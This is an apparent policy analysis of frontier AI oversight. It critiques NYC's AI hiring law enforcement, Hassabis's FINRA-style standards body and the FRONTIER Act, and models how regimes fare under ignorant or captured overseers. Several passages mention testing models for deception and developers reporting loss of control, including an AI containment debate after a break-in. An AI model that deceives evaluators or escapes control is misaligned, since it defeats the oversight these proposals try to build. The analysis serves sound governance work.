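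The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

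Oversight that relies on complaints can be expected to work poorly when the people affected can't see the harm. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her won't know to complain, and an employer can avoid attention by ignoring its duty to tell her.

The auditors found potential violations, so some employers may have done nothing wrong. The numbers also don't show whether the department was ignorant, short of staff or unwilling to act. But a legislature can order better inspections without knowing the cause. The comptroller was well placed to check the department's work because state voters elect him and the mayor can't fire him. His auditors could also look for missing notices and audits without judging whether any hiring software was biased.

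The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, could do similar work if the AI overseer were a federal body. It could inspect the overseer and publish its findings, but somebody else would have to act on them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the office's head can't carry out the laws, because Congress can remove him.

### Signs of failure

An overseer that never finds anything wrong may be failing, but a small number of cases can mislead. The competent licensor in the 100-model example refuses 9.25% of models on average, counting correct and mistaken refusals. The chance that it refuses none of n models is

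(1 − 0.0925)^n.

This is about 38% for ten models and 5% for 30. With only a few frontier developers, a clean record could take years to become suspicious. The calculation also assumes that 5% of models are dangerous, but nobody knows the real share.

Other signs can appear sooner, although each has a possible innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
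| No adverse findings over many models | The models were safe | Anyone, if the overseer publishes its decisions |
| Rechecks find problems that the overseer missed | The rechecker used a stricter standard | Another auditor |
| The overseer stops publishing | It found something that would help attackers | A court or a cleared reviewer |
| The top job stays vacant | Few qualified people want it | Anyone |
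| Emergency orders mostly affect one company | Its models are the most dangerous | A review panel that sees the reasons |
| Officials join developers soon after approving their models | Developers want the most skilled officials | An ethics office with employment records |

Any one of these signs could trigger a recheck of the overseer's recent work. Taking away its powers should require more, such as a recheck that confirms serious failures, two missed publication deadlines in a row, or a top job left vacant for six months. A clerk can verify a missed deadline or a vacancy, so the overseer's friends would find it hard to deny that one had occurred.

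### Who takes over

The backup overseer should not answer to anyone who could cause the failure that puts it in charge. For example, if the overseer's powers passed to a White House office after a six-month vacancy, a president who wanted those powers could get them just by leaving the job empty.

A failed overseer's powers can be divided among several bodies. Developers could send their reports to a second recipient from the start, so that nobody would need to recover them from the overseer later. A designated backup evaluator could take over testing, with a right of access that the failed overseer can't block, unlike the FDIC's access to Washington Mutual, which the bank's primary regulator could block. State attorneys general could enforce deadlines and publication duties.

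The power to block a model is the most dangerous to hand over, because the backup may be no better than the overseer it replaces. A legislature could let a court use that power temporarily, at the request of the backup evaluator or a state attorney general. The court would need evidence, so it might miss some dangers, but neither the evaluator nor the attorney general could shut down a developer alone. The original overseer could regain its powers after it filled the vacancy, cleared its overdue work and passed a recheck.

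A backup overseer that has never tested a frontier model will probably test one badly in an emergency. The levy could pay for the backup to evaluate one or two models a year while the main overseer is still working. Comparing their results would also serve as a regular recheck of the main overseer's work.

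## Two United States proposals put through the test

Two plans for overseeing frontier AI in the United States appeared in July 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a private standards body paid for mainly by AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. Hassabis, Obernolte and Trahan did not use the four-case test, which considers how a regime would work under good, ignorant and self-interested overseers. The results below come from applying that test to the texts of their plans.

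### A self-regulator for AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it.

His standards body would test models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, perhaps updating the tests every quarter. It would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed serious enough. Anthropic's Dario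 Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and that David Sacks, who had opposed AI licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation. Supporters argue that industry money could buy expertise and computing power that the government's testing center can't afford, and that an administration that rejects licensing might accept a voluntary start. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan under which the SEC would supervise the new body. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

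### What FINRA's record suggests

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. Kahn reports that FINRA didn't give any firm the label in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label.

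Suppose all 13 deserved the label and FINRA had only a 20% chance of catching each one. If those chances were independent, the probability of catching none would be

(1 − 0.2)^13 = 5.5%.

They probably weren't independent, since a slow start or one cautious policy would have affected every firm. SLCG also advises securities litigation firms, which may incline it to see more misconduct. The finding is good evidence that FINRA was slow to use the power, but we can't tell from it whether the reason was capture, ignorance or caution.

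Brad Bennett, who used to run enforcement at FINRA, thinks its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them now and then than to follow the rules.

An AI version of FINRA could be harder to keep independent. FINRA collects money from thousands of firms, but if five developers split the cost of the new body equally, each would supply a fifth of its budget. Each would then have the kind of leverage that Washington Mutual had over the Office of Thrift Supervision.

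Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think that a FINRA-style body could work but that Hassabis left the hardest choices open (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). They note concerns that conflicts of interest among a board's public members can gradually pull it away from the public's priorities, even though public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. They also point out that evaluators now see only what a developer chooses to show them, one release at a time.

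Their main remedy is to split the work into three parts. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Developers would commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one after a bad report.

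Nguyen and colleagues also want rules for secret findings in place before the first one arrives, because the body would be a prime target for spies. They would have it certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, since a test of one model on one day soon goes out of date. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Their plan accounts for ignorance by requiring the body to state openly that its early results deserve only provisional confidence.

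### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives more duties to bigger developers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, must register, publish its safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it followed that framework.

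The top tier covers developers with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. Each must hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't soften the report before officials see it.

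A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs and write the detailed rules. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". States could not impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this restriction.

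The bill went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September committee vote and new language on containing models. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

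On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update still guarantees evaluators access but has the government assign the evaluators. It also adds corrective orders, a new Commerce Department office and a provision allowing stricter state laws. How well these changes work will depend on the text, especially on who assigns the evaluators and how.

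### What still works in each case

The first four rows of the table change the standards body's leaders or the Commerce officials who run the FRONTIER Act. The last two rows assume that everyone else is competent and honest.

| Who fails | Standards body | FRONTIER Act, July version | What the November changes add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Good tests, which developers may ignore while review is voluntary | Nearly everything except compulsory repairs | Compulsory repairs |
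| Ignorant, public-spirited leaders | Developers' own tests | Incident reports and yearly audits | State rules |
| Informed, self-interested leaders | Security tests at government laboratories | Reports to states, and some state lawsuits | State rules |
| Ignorant, self-interested leaders | Developers' own tests | Yearly audits, though IVO checks may never start | State rules |
| One captured evaluator | Security tests at government laboratories | Rechecks, if the government orders them | Less reason to flatter developers |
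| One hostile political appointee | Testing and funding | Written reasons and time limits | Little |

Even with good overseers, the standards body is weak because developers can ignore it. Suppose it is as skilled as the competent licensor in the 100-model example and developers keep running their own tests. Three dangerous models reach it, and it flags 2.7 of them on average. If developers hold back half of the models it flags, 1.65 dangerous models still get out, and the public loses about 170 units. The loss would be 39.5 if models had to pass before release and 300 with no regime.

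Under the July bill, a developer has 14 days to tell its IVO how it will respond to the report, and the IVO then gives an opinion on the response. But the bill sets no explicit penalty for a developer that answers on time but declines to fix the problem. The government can suspend the model only if the danger is imminent. The corrective orders in the November version would presumably fill this gap.

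**Ignorant but public-spirited overseers.** An ignorant standards body does limited harm while review is voluntary, because developers still decide what to release and still have reason to test. It becomes dangerous when review is compulsory. Hassabis would make review compulsory only after the tests had been shown to work, but he doesn't say who would judge that. A body that doesn't understand the models may be slow to notice that its tests are poor.

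The FRONTIER Act requires a lot of an ignorant Under Secretary, who must find every element of an IVO's plan adequate before licensing the IVO. The standard is also hard to apply, because an IVO must decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model is acceptable only if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance.

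The simpler duties hold up better. Developers must report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted. An auditor can check whether a developer kept its own promises without knowing the right test for deception. The November version would also let states go further where the federal rules had a gap.

Ignorance is a realistic worry because the July bill does little to equip the new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a June draft authorized $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts, while the July bill creates the Under Secretary's post in a definition. The July bill's fees on developers cover only the cost of registration.

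If informed but self-interested overseers ran the standards body for its funders' benefit, they could choose tests that the funders would pass and a rival would fail. The body's power to coordinate a slowdown is the most troubling part of the plan, because it would also let a few large companies agree to hold back new products and keep their prices up. Testing at the US National Laboratories would still work, because their staff don't depend on the developers' money. However, Hassabis gives the laboratories a role only in areas relevant to national security, and the standards body would write the assessment protocols.

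A self-interested Under Secretary could license lenient IVOs. She could also raise the size thresholds to exempt a friendly company from the bill's duties, though she couldn't lower them to cover a rival. An increase requires public notice and can't take effect for at least 180 days, so outsiders would have time to object.

State attorneys general could also ask to receive the IVOs' reports and sue developers for violations. But no state can sue over a violation while a federal case about it is pending, so a US attorney general friendly to the developer could file first and proceed slowly. The November version seems to allow states to have their own laws, and a state with its own law would be harder to block.

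An ignorant and self-interested standards body that passes whatever its funders submit leaves the public relying on developers' own tests. If review became compulsory and developers then tested less, the result could be worse than having no oversight regime.

A lazy official could exploit a gap in the FRONTIER Act by doing nothing. Developers must hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on the work, so if she never does, the duty never begins. The yearly audits would still start a year after the bill becomes law, and under the November version states could again add their own rules.

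If one testing team were captured, its verdict would stand unless somebody repeated the work, because the standards body would do much of its own testing. Hassabis would encourage outside auditors to help but wouldn't require them to recheck anything. The government laboratories might catch a hidden problem in hacking or biology but would be less likely to catch one in deception.

Under the July bill, each developer picks its own IVO. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the first but is not required to. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless someone was killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main penalty an IVO faces is therefore losing its license, which may not outweigh the future fees that a lenient report could bring.

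If the government assigned evaluators, an IVO would gain less from a lenient report, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. But an official who can assign evaluators by hand could send a lenient one to a friend and a harsh one to a rival, so a lottery would be safer.

The standards body does best against a single hostile political appointee. Industry funds it, so a politician can't cut its budget, and it has no veto to misuse as long as review is voluntary. An SEC chair could still pressure the board. The plan also leaves the government's existing powers in place, including the one Commerce used against Anthropic in June.

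The FRONTIER Act would limit those powers and create a new one. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order after making a preliminary judgment that a risk was imminent, and in urgent cases could do so without first warning the developer. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the order, which would last up to 45 days. Congress would get a copy within three days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the evidence and justify the order, but the Secretary's own department would run the hearing.

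No court could review the order during that period, except on a claim that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a complaint that a particular order was political retaliation. The government's restrictions on Fable lasted less than three weeks, so a Secretary with a grudge could impose the same restrictions under this bill and lift them before any judge reviewed them. A longer shutdown would need a final order, which courts can review and which expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

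The bill also makes its emergency section the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as the "diversion risks" Commerce cited in June. The November changes don't obviously help, and a hostile official could misuse corrective orders too.

The SAFE AI Act, another federal proposal and so far an outline, also contains an emergency power that would change the comparison. Combined with Hassabis's plan, it would let the government act on a bad test result while review was still voluntary, but the standards body would lose its main advantage in the last row. Combined with the FRONTIER Act, it could give officials a choice of two emergency powers, and a hostile official would choose the one with weaker limits. As a safeguard, the FRONTIER Act recognizes another emergency power only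 if the law creating that power expressly refers to the Act's emergency section.

### How firm the entries are

The entries about deadlines, lawsuits and expiry dates in the July bill are the most certain, because they come from its text. The Gujarat experiment supports the entry on assigning evaluators, although pollution is easier to measure than a model's danger. FINRA's record supports the view that an industry-funded body may be lenient, but one body in another industry can't show how likely that is.

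The rest is judgment, because nobody knows how many developers would heed a voluntary warning, whether they would keep running their own tests, or whether state attorneys general could understand an IVO's report. The November column is the least certain because it depends on provisions that Trahan had only summarized.

### The most useful changes

The standards body most needs an outside check before its review becomes compulsory. Researchers could give it 20 test models, ten with a hidden dangerous ability and ten without, and require it to classify at least 15 correctly. A body that guessed at random would pass about 2% of the time, and one that flagged every model would get ten right and fail. The trial would delay compulsory review, and developers could release dangerous models in the meantime. Success with planted dangers also doesn't guarantee success with real ones. The AI researcher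 Yoshua Bengio has called for a clear path from voluntary to mandatory review, and this trial could be one step on it.

The second change, which Nguyen and colleagues propose, is to tie several years of funding to guaranteed access and pay for the standards with money from outside the industry. Developers would lose their leverage over the body, but if Congress funded the standards, politicians could threaten to cut the money. It would be easier to remove the power to coordinate a slowdown, or to require a court to approve each use of it, though a court might act too slowly in an emergency.

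Assigning IVOs to developers by lottery would be the FRONTIER Act's strongest protection against a captured evaluator. But developers would sometimes get an evaluator that knew little about their systems, and the lottery would offer little protection if only two or three IVOs existed. The bill also needs a deadline for the Under Secretary to license evaluators. If none were licensed by then, somebody else, such as a panel of judges or a group of state attorneys general, would have to name temporary ones.

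The security-cleared panel suggested for emergency license refusals could also review provisional orders. This would protect developers from a hostile Secretary, but the panel might wrongly lift an order on a dangerous model, and a few more people would have access to secrets.

Protecting whistleblowers would have much smaller drawbacks. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill dropped the June draft's protections, although it lets any member of the public report a serious incident confidentially. An employee could therefore report a danger and lose her job for it. The advocacy group ARI also objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers have no way to report violations of the Act itself. Restoring the protections would bring some mistaken complaints and perhaps some leaks, but it would help in every case in the table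 where the people in charge don't want to know.
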